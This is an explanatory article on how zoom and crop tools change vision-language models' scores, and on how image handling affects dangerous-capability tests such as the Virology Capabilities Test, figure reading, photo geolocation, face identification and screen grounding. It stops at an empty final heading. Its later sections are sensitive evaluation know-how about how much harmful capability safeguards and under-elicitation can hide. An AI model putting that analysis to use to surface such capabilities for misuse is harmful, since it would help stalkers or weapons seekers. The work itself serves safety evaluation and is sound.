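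Much of the remaining code guards against failures unrelated to perception. Every crop stays in the conversation, so the program saves the crops as high-quality JPEGs to keep the request below Anthropic's limit of 32 megabytes. If Claude names an impossible region, it gets an error message and can try again. The loop stops after 20 rounds, and if Claude hasn't answered by then, the program prompts it to answer from what it has seen. Without that prompt, an evaluator would mark Claude wrong for running out of zooms, which METR would class as a spurious failure.

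Yasser and Abrams demonstrate the loop on a six-line chart they generated. The question is which of two lines is higher at month 48, where they are about 8 pixels apart and near a crossing. Claude Fable 5 answered correctly in 4 of 40 runs without the tool and in 40 of 40 with it. Guessing would have given about 20 correct answers, so the errors were systematic. Claude usually said the lines had already crossed. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer would therefore still have given the wrong answer.

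The chart measured 1325×777 pixels, well within Claude's limits, so Claude had every pixel from the start. Enlargement alone corrected the answer, as it did for many of the failures Ge and colleagues studied in small open models. However, Yasser and Abrams tuned the distance between the lines to suit Fable 5, so the demonstration doesn't show how often zooming reverses an answer. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was right in only 1 of 10 runs on the same chart, even with the tool.

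### A test on professional charts

For a broader measurement, Yasser and Abrams used Chartography, a set of 100 questions from Surge AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The questions cover charts that specialists use at work, such as survival curves, wind roses, contour maps and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of different widths. A professional who works with such charts wrote each question and supplied the answer, the steps for reaching it and a range of acceptable values. In one question, the task is to find the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The answer is 100.5 cm, and anything from 100 to 101 cm counts as correct.

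In July 2026, Yasser and Abrams asked two Claude models every question once without the zoom tool and once with it. Another model graded the answers. They estimated the costs from a sample of 30 questions, leaving out the grading:

| Model | Score without tool | Score with tool | Cost per question without tool | Cost per question with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% | $0.08 | $0.95 |
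| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% | $0.02 | $0.64 |

The elicitation gap is 44 points for Fable 5 and 31 for Sonnet 5. Dividing the added cost per question by the added share of correct answers gives the price of each extra correct answer:

Fable 5: ($0.95 − $0.08) / 0.44 ≈ $1.98

Sonnet 5: ($0.64 − $0.02) / 0.31 = $2.00

Running the whole test on Fable 5 cost about $87 more with the tool than without it, a trivial sum for a safety evaluation. A company with a million chart questions a month would pay an extra $870,000, so it might have good reason to leave the tool out. Sonnet 5 with the tool beat Fable 5 without it, which means the choice of setup affected the score more than the choice between these two models.

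Surge AI sorted the models' mistakes into five types, and zooming in should help with some more than others. Models overlook thin or overlapping features. On one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Models also follow the right curve but misread its value, for example by placing a peak two gridlines too low. Zooming in could plausibly correct both kinds of mistake.

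Zooming and editing are less likely to help with three-dimensional surface plots, where no model used the projected gridlines that people rely on. They also wouldn't supply knowledge of professional conventions. In one question, the model must find how wide a layer of protective stone has to be below a drainage pipe, for a flow smaller than any the chart covers. Engineers would use the lowest plotted value, but most models extended the curve beyond the chart. The last type of error is a small misreading or an early rounding that spoils an otherwise correct calculation. Zooming might prevent the misreading but not the rounding. Surge AI does not report how common each type is, so the breakdown can't explain how Fable 5 gained 44 points.

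The tool also gave Claude extra steps and many more tokens, and Yasser and Abrams did not control for this. Surge AI found that more computation did not reliably improve scores, because longer reasoning often left an incorrect observation uncorrected. Extra reasoning in words therefore probably does not explain most of the gain. A run in which the tool returned sham crops would test this directly.

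### Whether newer models still need the tool

When Surge AI introduced *Chartography*, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. By late November 2026, the leaderboard listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Each developer's scores had risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 46.2%, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had scored 34%.

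The leaderboard lists each model's reasoning setting but not whether the model had tools. Fable 5 scores 34.8% on it and Sonnet 5 scores 16.6%. These scores are close to the 29% and 13% that Yasser and Abrams measured without a tool, and far below what they measured with one. Surge AI therefore probably tested these two models, and likely the newer ones too, without a zoom tool.

If so, the best models now do almost as well in a single look as Fable 5 did with the tool in July. Gemini 4 Argon can't gain 44 points from the tool, as Fable 5 did, because it is only 28.4 points short of a perfect score on this test. The tool could still help. It cut Fable 5's error rate from 71% to 27% and Sonnet 5's from 87% to 56%. If it cut Gemini 4 Argon's error rate in the same proportion, the model would score between 82% and 89%. The score could be lower if better models no longer make the errors that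 zooming corrects but still make others. Surge AI publishes no scores with a zoom tool for the newest models, so the size of their elicitation gap remains unknown.

### Thinking with images

In the loop above, the evaluator builds the tool, but some models crop and zoom as part of their normal reasoning. OpenAI calls this "thinking with images", and *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 model with popularising it. Yasser and Abrams note that a model that can run code will typically write its own script to crop and enlarge an image when it needs to.

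An evaluation can include an unplanned zoom tool if the model can run code that opens the image file. If one lab lets a model run code and another does not, their scores on the same images may differ widely, even though both describe the test as having no zoom tool. Reports of visual scores should state whether the model could run code and whether that code could open the image file.

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisualToolBench, a test built around image editing. Users' photographs are often imperfect, so the tasks require a model to crop, edit or enhance an image and then combine what it finds with the output of other tools. About half of the 1,204 open-ended tasks span several turns of conversation, and every task has a detailed marking scheme. The best model, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, passed 18.68% of the tasks.

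Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models benefited from a variety of image manipulations, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. Access to a tool is therefore not enough to ensure good elicitation. An evaluator who tried image tools only with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have found no elicitation gap and might have concluded that the tasks were too hard for tools to help. The tested models date from 2025, so the result shows that models can differ in whether they benefit from image tools, but not which current models do.

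### Training a model to zoom

Researchers have tried to teach small open models this skill through reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions with a zoom tool available, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 are the best-known results. Pixel Reasoner adds a curiosity reward to encourage the model to work with the image. Mini-o3 learned to carry out long searches with many zooms through training in which another model judged only whether its final answer was right.

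All three score well. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, tested them under one protocol and measured 84.8% on V\* for DeepEyes, 83.8% for Pixel Reasoner and 87.4% for Mini-o3, compared with 77.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of the same size without a tool. It would be natural to credit zooming with the difference. But training on thousands of visual questions may have improved the model's single look as well, and writing out a request for a crop gives the model extra computation whatever the crop contains. Three comparisons separate these effects:

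| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training, both without the tool | The single-pass test | Better perception in one look |
| With and without the tool, after training | The model's weights | The tool, including the extra steps it brings |
| Real crops and sham crops | The weights and the availability of zooming | The content of the crop |

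### How much comes from training alone

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to zoom, using about 15,000 questions and rewarding only correct final answers. They tested each model at 21 points during training, with and without the tool, on six sets of questions about fine detail. This lets them split the improvement into two parts:

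change in score with tool = change in score without tool + change in the tool's advantage

The change in performance without the tool made up 70% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL, counting both increases and decreases. For Qwen3-VL, the remaining 22% was a decline in the tool's advantage, because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

As a control, Ma and colleagues gave both models the same training without any tool. When tested on a single look at the image, these copies scored 64.4% and 67.8%, almost the same as the 63.6% and 68.1% scored by the copies trained with zooming. Training on the questions therefore improved single-look accuracy whether or not the model could zoom during training.

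Offering a tool can also lower a model's score. Before training, the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average score from 48.4% to 42.2%, while it raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-VL to crop and zoom, but not Qwen2.5-VL. Much of the drop came from the prompt, since Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.6% when the researchers described the tool but did not let it run. Giving a zoom tool to a model that has never used one may therefore lower its score, so evaluators should test it both with the tool and with a plain question.

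Ma and colleagues divided the tool's advantage into gains and losses:

tool's advantage = wrong answers corrected − right answers lost

Training mainly reduced the losses and did little to increase the number of corrections. Questions the models still got wrong without the tool remained hard to correct with it. The researchers conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it.

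They also examined 370 questions, from three of the sets, that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong before and after training, with and without the tool. The model never zoomed in 271 cases. They inspected 100 of these and judged that the model should have zoomed for 82 of them. In the 99 cases where it did zoom, it chose the wrong region 52 times and gave a wrong answer from a good crop 37 times. In the other 10, the detail was still hard to make out.

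Judging by these proportions, missed opportunities to zoom account for about 60% of the 370 failures. A prompt that insists on zooming may not be enough to fix this. When Ma and colleagues added a reward for using the tool, it mostly changed how often the models zoomed and did not bring sustained improvement on hard questions. Deciding to zoom and choosing the right region appear to need separate attention.

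### Whether the crop matters

A zoom can precede a correct answer without contributing to it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by running six open models with their normal tool, without it, and with a tool that returned a random region of the same shape instead of the one requested. Their V\* results for five of the models were:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
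|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme, which edits images by writing code | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes did equally well with real crops, random crops or no crops, so zooming did not measurably contribute to its high score. Pixel Reasoner and Thyme did slightly better with the tool, and random crops preserved part of that gain, but these differences amount to at most seven of the 191 questions in V\*.

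*Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger benefit for DeepEyes on V\*, from 81.2% without the tool to 85.6% with it. Averaged over four sets of questions, the gain was only 2.0 points for DeepEyes and 0.6 for Thyme.

The collapse of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B with random crops shows that both models' answers depend on what the tool returns. It does not measure how much the real crops helped, because random crops made the models far less accurate than they were without the tool. The models often recognized that a crop showed the wrong region and kept calling the tool for another. Mini-o3 reached the limit on tool calls in 85% of attempts, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 59%. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below its normal level.

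For a cleaner measurement, they looked at one zoom at a time. They defined the model's lead for the correct answer as

g = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

and measured it after the real crop and after a random one, with everything the model had written up to that point unchanged. The difference is the contribution of the crop's content:

visual evidence gain = g after real crop − g after random crop

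In DeepEyes, each zoom raised the lead by an average of 0.41 with the real crop and 0.36 with a random one, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase came from requesting the zoom, regardless of what the tool returned. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop raised the lead by 0.20 and the random crop by almost nothing, so the content of the crop accounted for almost all of the effect. Mini-o3 fell in between, with increases of 0.11 for the real crop and 0.05 for the random one.

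Wang and colleagues call the benefit of visual tools an illusion because a minority of attempts produces most of it. Qwen3-VL-8B made well-timed, informative zooms in 21% of attempts, and these added 7.6 points, while the other attempts slightly reduced the total. In 64% of its zooms, the model was already nearly certain of the right answer.

The word "illusion" fits DeepEyes but is too strong for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 84% of the questions correctly without help, so zooming can improve its results on only the other 16%, and any useful tool would show a benefit in only a minority of attempts. The audit shows that many of the model's zooms are wasted, which costs money and time but does not change its 91.1% accuracy.

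### Teaching a model to use what it sees

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models waste zooms because of how they are trained. If training rewards only the final answer, a useful crop and a pointless one get the same reward whenever the answer is right. They did not test this explanation, but Peng and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing it.

Peng and colleagues ask two questions about every zoom. To find out whether the model needed it, they compare the probability of the correct answer after the crop with the probability if the model answers immediately. To find out whether the model used the crop, they replace it with random patches of the same size:

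need = P(correct, with real crop) − P(correct, answering at once)

use = P(correct, with real crop) − P(correct, with random patches)

A zoom passes if both values exceed a small threshold. This standard is strict because a zoom fails if it only confirms an answer to which the model already assigned high confidence. On V\*, 87% of DeepEyes's zooms failed at least one of the two tests, as did 68% of Pixel Reasoner's and 41% of Mini-o3's. Ge and colleagues later based their own sham crops on the random patches.

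The researchers then trained two copies of the same model on the same questions for the same length of time. For one copy, only the final answer counted. The other also received a small bonus for each zoom that passed both tests on the way to a correct answer, and paid a small charge for every other zoom. The results were:

| | Reward for the answer only | Reward for useful zooms as well |
|---|---|---|
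| V\* | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Zooms per V\* question | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| V\* zooms that failed a test | 82.1% | 31.4% |

Both copies zoomed about equally often, so the improvement came from better zooms rather than more of them. The share of failed zooms can overstate the improvement, because the training directly rewarded what it measures. In a separate check that avoids this problem, the researchers stopped each V\* attempt at the first zoom and asked for an answer. Compared with answering at once, seeing the real crop lowered the score of the copy trained on answers alone by 1.1 points and raised the other copy's score by 6.8 points. The other copy's overall advantage was also largest, at 15.8 points, on the third of questions with the smallest targets, where zooming ought to matter most.

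A score measured with a zoom tool can therefore also be under-elicited. An evaluator who tested the first copy would have attributed to the tool a gain of about 3 points over the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but better training could raise that gain to 12.5 points. This matters most for open models, which anyone can train further.

All three audits used small open models, so their results may not apply to a commercial model such as Fable 5. Fable 5's gain on Chartography is about twice the largest tool effect that Wang and colleagues measured, which was 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on a set of difficult visual searches. Measuring Peng and colleagues' two values requires the model's probabilities, which commercial services may not provide. But an evaluator who runs the loop from Anthropic's guide controls what the tool returns, which is enough to compare real crops with random ones. Given Mini-o3's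 behaviour, the program should also require an answer at the call limit, because otherwise the evaluator may count an unfinished search as a failure of perception.

### Training the benefit into a single look

If practice with a zoom tool mostly improves a model's single look, it may be possible to aim for that improvement directly. *Zooming without Zooming* proposes using crops to create training questions and then leaving them out of the test. The method works as follows:

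1. Software finds objects in a large collection of images and cuts out small regions, for example those covering less than a tenth of the picture.
2. Large models look at each region on its own and write questions about its details. They then answer the questions several times, and the software keeps only those on which the answers largely agree.
3. The software attaches each question to the full image. It draws a box around the region and mentions the box in the question, because a question such as "What colour is the cup?" may be clear in a crop but ambiguous in a picture with several cups.
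4. A smaller model tries the questions, and the software discards those that it finds too easy.
5. The model in training practises on the full images and earns a reward for correct answers.

The large models answer more reliably from the crop than from the full image, so the smaller model has better labels to learn from. During the test, the smaller model receives the full image, without a box or a tool.

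Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 74,000 such questions. Its V\* score rose from 86.4% to 91.1%, slightly above the original model's 90.1% with its official zoom tool. On HR-Bench 8K, its score rose from 74.6% to 82.0%, compared with 78.0% for the original model with the tool. The trained model also answered about ten times as fast as the versions that zoomed.

The crops were essential to this result. In a smaller trial with 10,000 questions, training on questions that the teachers wrote from crops led to a V\* score of 91.6%. When the teachers wrote the questions from the full image instead, the score was 84.8%, which is lower than before training.

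The same procedure, with people checking the results, produced ZoomBench, the set of questions about small details that Ge and colleagues also used. It has 845 questions on counting, text, colour, structure, materials and the identity of objects. Each question comes with both the full image and a crop of the relevant region, so an evaluator can ask it both ways and subtract. Wei and colleagues call the difference the zooming gap. It is an elicitation gap measured with an oracle crop:

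| Model | Full image | Crop only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9% | 63.1% | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1% | 72.1% | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.2% | 70.1% | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3% | 78.3% | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3% | 73.3% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 58.1% | 73.4% | 15.3 |

Larger models did better in both columns, but the gap stayed wide. Qwen3-VL-235B has about 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B, but its gap is only 2 points narrower. The gap also depends on the kind of detail. When Gemini 3 Flash had to find the detail in the full image, it lost 9 points on questions about text and 25 on questions about structure. Counting was difficult even in the crop, where GPT-5.1 answered 52% of the questions correctly. These models predate the current frontier, so today's gaps may be smaller.

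Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 20.2 points on full images and by 10.3 points on crops, which already isolate the relevant detail. About half of the improvement on full images may therefore come from better recognition, and the rest from getting better at finding the detail in a crowded picture.

ZoomBench probably exaggerates the improvement. The same team made the test and the training questions with the same procedure, so the model had trained on questions of a very similar style. On V\* and HR-Bench 8K, which other researchers built, the gains were 4.7 and 7.4 points. Counting hardly improved outside ZoomBench, with the score on a separate set of counting questions rising from 29.0% to 32.4%.

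Even with that discount, the experiment weakens any claim that a low single-pass score marks the limit of what a model can perceive. After Wei and colleagues trained the model, it answered many more questions correctly in one look at the same images, with no change to its design. They used far more training than the small amount METR's standard allows, but the trial with 10,000 questions had already brought the ZoomBench score to 52.9%.

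Training a model to answer in a single pass also has a drawback for evaluators, because it leaves them no crop to inspect. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* points out that explicit zooming shows which region of the image an answer is based on, provided the model actually uses the crop.

Wei and colleagues argue that training can replace zooming because a crop usually adds no information to what the model already has. That was true in their experiments, where the model received every image at full resolution. They acknowledge that it isn't true when software has shrunk a very large image, so a model used through a service that limits image size will still need the crop.

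## Dangerous-capability tests that depend on images

Developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, and some of these tests include images. If a model receives a shrunken image and can't enlarge it, it may fail a question that it would answer correctly for a malicious user who crops the image first. To judge how likely this is, readers of the results need to know whether the images were shrunk and whether the model could enlarge them.

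Developers who publish this information usually put it in a system card, a report on a new model's testing and safeguards. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that it did not release to the general public, Anthropic gives results for these four tests, among others:

| Test | What the model does | Score | Image resolution | Image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Judges statements about virology | 57.4% | Not stated | None mentioned |
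| LAB-Bench FigQA | Answers questions about figures in biology papers | 79.7% without tools, 89.0% with | Not stated | Crop tool and Python |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locates an item in a screenshot | 79.5% without tools, 92.8% with | Not stated | Crop tool and Python |
| OSWorld | Completes tasks on a computer | 79.6% | 1080p | Not stated |

Only the VCT is part of Anthropic's dangerous-capability assessment for this model. The other three tests measure general skills that a harmful project might also need. Anthropic therefore gives the least information about image handling for the test most directly related to risk.

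### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. It tests specialist knowledge of virology, and developers use it to estimate whether a model could stand in for an expert adviser. Anthropic treats VCT results as evidence about a threat it calls CB-1, in which a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

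Each question combines text and images with several statements that may be true or false. In the version Anthropic uses, the model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no credit for a partly correct selection. If a question has k statements and the model judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the mark is

P(question correct) = pᵏ

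Suppose that every question had five statements. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, and a model that judged 90% of statements correctly would score 59%. Improving that 90% to 93% would raise the score to about 70%. Under this kind of marking, a modest improvement in reading the images could raise the score substantially.

Virology experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 47.7% for that model and 42.9% for Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in early 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%. In its later card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports 56% for that model, 50% for Opus 4.7 and 47% for Opus 4.8. The company has since released Mythos 5.2.

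These scores don't measure how much of the test depends on vision. Anthropic describes the VCT as questions about virology "that include images", but its cards do not give the share of questions that a model could answer from the text alone. Rerunning the test without the images would help estimate that share. If a model scored 50% with images and 45% without them, better image handling could matter for only part of the test. If its score without images were 5% instead, nearly all of its marks would depend on the images.

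It is also unclear whether the models could zoom in on images. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search and research tools for knowledge tests related to biological risk, and revised its prompts after studying failures, but it mentions no image tool for the VCT, a virology test. In the same system card, Anthropic reports expanding the image tools for its general capability tests by adding a Python environment with image-analysis libraries. It did not change its earlier implementation of the VCT, so Mythos Preview probably took that test without the new tools, and the published score may understate what it could do with them.

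Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. Every model listed here scored about twice that average or more, so it would matter little for this threshold if the scores understated the models' abilities. A zoom tool could matter more for a weaker model that scored just below the expert average.

### Reading scientific figures

FutureHouse, a research organisation, developed LAB-Bench to measure how well models do practical work in biology. The benchmark's FigQA questions require models to interpret complex figures from research papers. FigQA is a proxy for dangerous capabilities and contains no questions about weapons. The reasoning is that a model that can read the biology literature well can speed up many kinds of research, including harmful kinds. Anthropic also notes that progress on such skills can accelerate beneficial research as well as lower barriers to misuse.

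Anthropic has measured FigQA several times with slightly different setups:

| Model and report | Tools in the stronger setup | Without tools | With tools | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, in its own card | Crop tool | 54.9% | 69.2% | 14.3 |
| Opus 4.5, in the Opus 4.6 card | Crop tool | 56.6% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
| Opus 4.6, in its own card | Crop tool | 58.0% | 78.3% | 20.3 |
| Opus 4.6, in the Mythos Preview card | Crop tool and Python | 58.5% | 75.1% | 16.6 |
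| Sonnet 4.6, in the Mythos Preview card | Crop tool and Python | 59.3% | 76.7% | 17.4 |
| Mythos Preview, in its own card | Crop tool and Python | 79.7% | 89.0% | 9.3 |

Human experts scored 77% in the original LAB-Bench study.

In the first comparison, Anthropic added both the crop tool and extended reasoning in the stronger setup, so the result does not isolate the tool's effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for Opus 4.5 with reasoning in both setups. Without tools, the model scored only 1.7 points higher with reasoning than without it. Most of the improvement in the first comparison therefore seems to come from the crop tool, as one would expect if the main difficulty were reading the figures.

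Anthropic used four LAB-Bench tasks in its biological-risk assessment of Opus 4.5, and it considered the threshold reached if a well-elicited model matched or beat people on all four. Opus 4.5 did so on the questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. It stayed under the threshold only because it scored below the human baseline on FigQA, which tests figure reading.

For this assessment, Anthropic gave the model the same kind of crop tool as in its general capability tests, and both parts of the card report the same FigQA score. This elicited more of the model's capability than a single-pass evaluation without the tool, in which the model would have appeared to be about 22 points below human experts instead of about 8.

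The next model, Opus 4.6, scored 58.0% with a single look at each figure, well below the expert baseline, and 78.3% with the crop tool, slightly above it. By then, Anthropic no longer listed the LAB-Bench tasks among its biological-risk tests, so the difference did not determine whether the model crossed a safety threshold, though it could have under the earlier rule.

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 again a few months later, its score with tools fell 3.2 points to 75.1%, back below the human baseline. The new test offered more tools and used a different model to mark the answers, because the old one sometimes failed to format its marks properly. Those failures had lowered scores, especially after long tool use, so the replacement should have raised the score. Anthropic does not explain the drop. Chance variation between runs may account for some of it, and the larger set of tools may have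 suited the model less well than a simple crop. When a model scores this close to a baseline, the choice between reasonable setups can determine whether it exceeds it.

Marking also changed the elicitation gap on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. In the original test, Opus 4.6 scored 68.5% without tools and 77.4% with them. In the re-run it scored 61.5% and 78.9%, so the gap nearly doubled. Anthropic reports that this model's CharXiv score is noticeably lower when the marker can see the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Part of the change in the gap therefore reflects the marking rather than the model's visual ability.

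Python tools also make the gap harder to interpret, because image-analysis libraries can do some of the visual work for the model, such as measuring the height of a bar or finding all the pixels of one colour. A researcher studying vision should therefore separate the effect of code from that of cropping. The distinction matters less for a misuse assessment, because someone misusing the model can run the same free software.

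Without tools, Mythos Preview scored higher than the human experts. Tools raised its score by less than they raised the scores of the two 4.6 models, partly because it had fewer errors left to correct. They removed 46% of its errors, compared with 40% for Opus 4.6. FigQA scores show clear progress in reading figures, but they don't measure whether the model can act on what it reads. A low score wouldn't establish much either, since a paper's text often repeats a figure's main result and a user can type in the numbers.

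### Working out where a photograph was taken

A model that can work out where a photograph was taken could help someone stalk a person or find a shelter with a secret address. The six tests under the multimodal heading of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 cover charts, scientific figures and computer screens. None of them tests photo geolocation or the identification of people, so high scores on them are weak evidence about the model's potential for this kind of harm.

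A basic geolocation test shows the model photographs whose coordinates the evaluator knows, asks where each was taken and measures the distance between the answer and the true location. The evaluator then reports the share of answers that fall within, for example, 1 kilometre and 200 kilometres. Shrinking the images may affect these two figures very differently. Vegetation, road markings and building styles can narrow a picture to a region even after heavy shrinking, but finding the street often requires reading a shop name or a sign, which the same shrinking may make illegible.

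Cropping should therefore help most at short distances, where the potential harm is also greatest. An evaluator who reported only whether the model named the right country could miss a large elicitation gap at street level.

Web search complicates the comparison because it may help only after the model has read something to search for. Suppose a model places 10% of photographs on the right street. With only a zoom tool, it can read more shop names but does not know where the shops are, and with only search, it has no names to look up. Either tool alone might raise the score by only a few points, while both together might raise it to 50%. Testing the tools separately would understate what an ordinary user with both could learn, so the evaluator needs to test them together.

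A geolocation score can also be too high. Many cameras save coordinates in the image file, and a model that can run code may read them. Popular photographs may appear in the training data along with their captions. Using new photographs with the metadata removed avoids both problems.

### Refusals and the identification of people

Identifying a person in a photograph can require recognising a face or reading clues such as a name badge, a team shirt or a caption. Enlarging the image should help most with small text. It may also help the model recognise a face in a crowd, but only if the model has already learned whose face it is.

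Developers may train a model not to name people from their faces, even when it could. Its answer to "Who is this?" then depends on policy as well as ability. If an evaluator marks every refusal as wrong, the score is

score = (1 − r) × a

where r is the share of questions the model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest. A model that refuses 92% of the questions and answers five in eight of the remainder correctly scores 5%. The 5% describes what a user of that service would usually get. It does not show that the model can recognise only one person in twenty.

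A model's accuracy on the questions it answers is an unreliable estimate of its ability to identify people in photographs, because those questions could be much easier than the ones it refuses. For example, the model may answer when a caption reveals the name and refuse when it has only the face. Evaluators can learn more by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safety training. They can also ask the model whether two photographs show the same person, which tests part of the same ability without requiring a name.

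Tests of a model's willingness to help with harmful tasks don't measure its ability to do them. In conversations designed to draw out harmful help with tracking and surveillance, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an unacceptable response 4% of the time and Opus 4.1 did so 3% of the time, a difference that Anthropic calls statistically insignificant. These low rates are evidence that the safeguards worked in those conversations, but someone who stole a model and removed its safeguards could still use whatever ability it had.

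Anthropic reduces the effect of refusals on its biological-risk tests by running both normal and helpful-only versions of its models and reporting the highest score. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the questions that Mythos Preview got wrong on the VCT. Outside evaluators often have access only to the released model, and the usual ways of raising its score can also increase refusals. Extended reasoning raised Opus 4.5's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.18% to 0.27%. Both rates are tiny, but Anthropic found that the extra refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, and dangerous-capability tests cover some of these subjects.

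Published comparisons need the same care. On the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the scores for three other Claude models come from runs with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. The page labels its Chartography results "no tools", meaning they come from a single look at each chart. Both details help readers tell whether a score describes a product or the limit of a model's ability.

Refusals can be hard to tell apart from visual failures. A model may respond that it can't make out a face because its training discourages it from naming anyone, or it may decline a question because it can't find the object. Carvalho and colleagues saw the second case with GPT-4.1 nano, whose refusals nearly disappeared when it received crops. Evaluators can separate the two by repeating the task with harmless content. If a model reads small print on a bottle of vinegar but not print of the same size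 and clarity on a bottle with a hazard symbol, poor visual ability is probably not the reason.

### Finding a control on a screen

An AI agent that operates a computer through its screen has to recognise the right button and click inside it. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill in isolation. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and an instruction, and has to locate the item the instruction refers to. Researchers at the National University of Singapore and other institutions built the test, which has 1,581 tasks from 23 programs on three operating systems. On average, the target covers less than 0.1% of the screen.

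A target that covers 0.1% of a 4K screen has the same area as a square about 91 pixels wide. Under Claude's lower image limits, that square would shrink to about 35 pixels wide, with an area of about one and a half visual tokens. Under the higher limits, it would be about 61 pixels wide and cover nearly five tokens. These numbers only illustrate the difficulty, because Anthropic does not state what size of screenshot the models received in its tests.

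Anthropic measured the following scores, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Without tools | With crop tool and Python | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0% | 82.4% | 17.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% | 13.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 by more than 7 points without tools, but Opus 4.6 led with tools by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet's lead in the single-pass test would therefore mislead a company choosing a model for an agent that can zoom. Because tools raised the two models' scores by different amounts, evaluators can't correct single-pass scores by adding the same number of points to every model.

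The gap can grow over a long task. Suppose an agent has to click 20 targets as hard as those in ScreenSpot-Pro and one mistake ends the attempt. With Mythos Preview's two scores, the chances of success would be

without tools: 0.795²⁰ ≈ 1%

with tools: 0.928²⁰ ≈ 22%

Real agents do better than this, because most buttons are larger and an agent can notice a wrong click and try again. On OSWorld, where a model uses a mouse and keyboard to edit documents, browse the web and manage files, Mythos Preview completed 79.6% of the tasks in up to 100 steps each. Anthropic used 1080p screenshots, the default setting, and does not say whether the model could zoom in. If it could not, the score may understate what an agent with a zoom tool could do, especially in programs with dense menus.

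An agent that can use ordinary software autonomously could cause several kinds of harm, such as running fraudulent accounts, operating a stolen remote desktop or continuing a cyberattack in a program that has no command line. It may be unable to do these tasks at all if it can't read the interface. But a lot of cyber work, such as finding flaws in source code or sending commands to a server, is done in text, and a sharper image would not help with it. A low ScreenSpot-Pro score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in cyber operations.

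XBOW, a company that builds automated systems for finding security flaws, has its own visual-acuity test. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly scored 54.5% on it and Opus 4.7 reportedly scored 98.5%, but both figures are second-hand and unconfirmed. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much better the newer model sees. Opus 4.7 also accepts about three times as many visual tokens per image as Opus 4.6, so the model and its input changed together. The total improvement has two parts:

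total gain = gain from the new model at the old limit + gain from the higher limit with the new model

An evaluator can measure how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from larger images by testing Opus 4.7 on images shrunk to the old limit. If it still scored near 98%, most of the gain would come from the model. If its score fell to about 55%, the older model's low score would mainly reflect the size of the images it received. In that case, anyone relying on the low score as a sign of safety should have expected it to rise as soon as the image limit was raised.

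### Where better perception would change the danger

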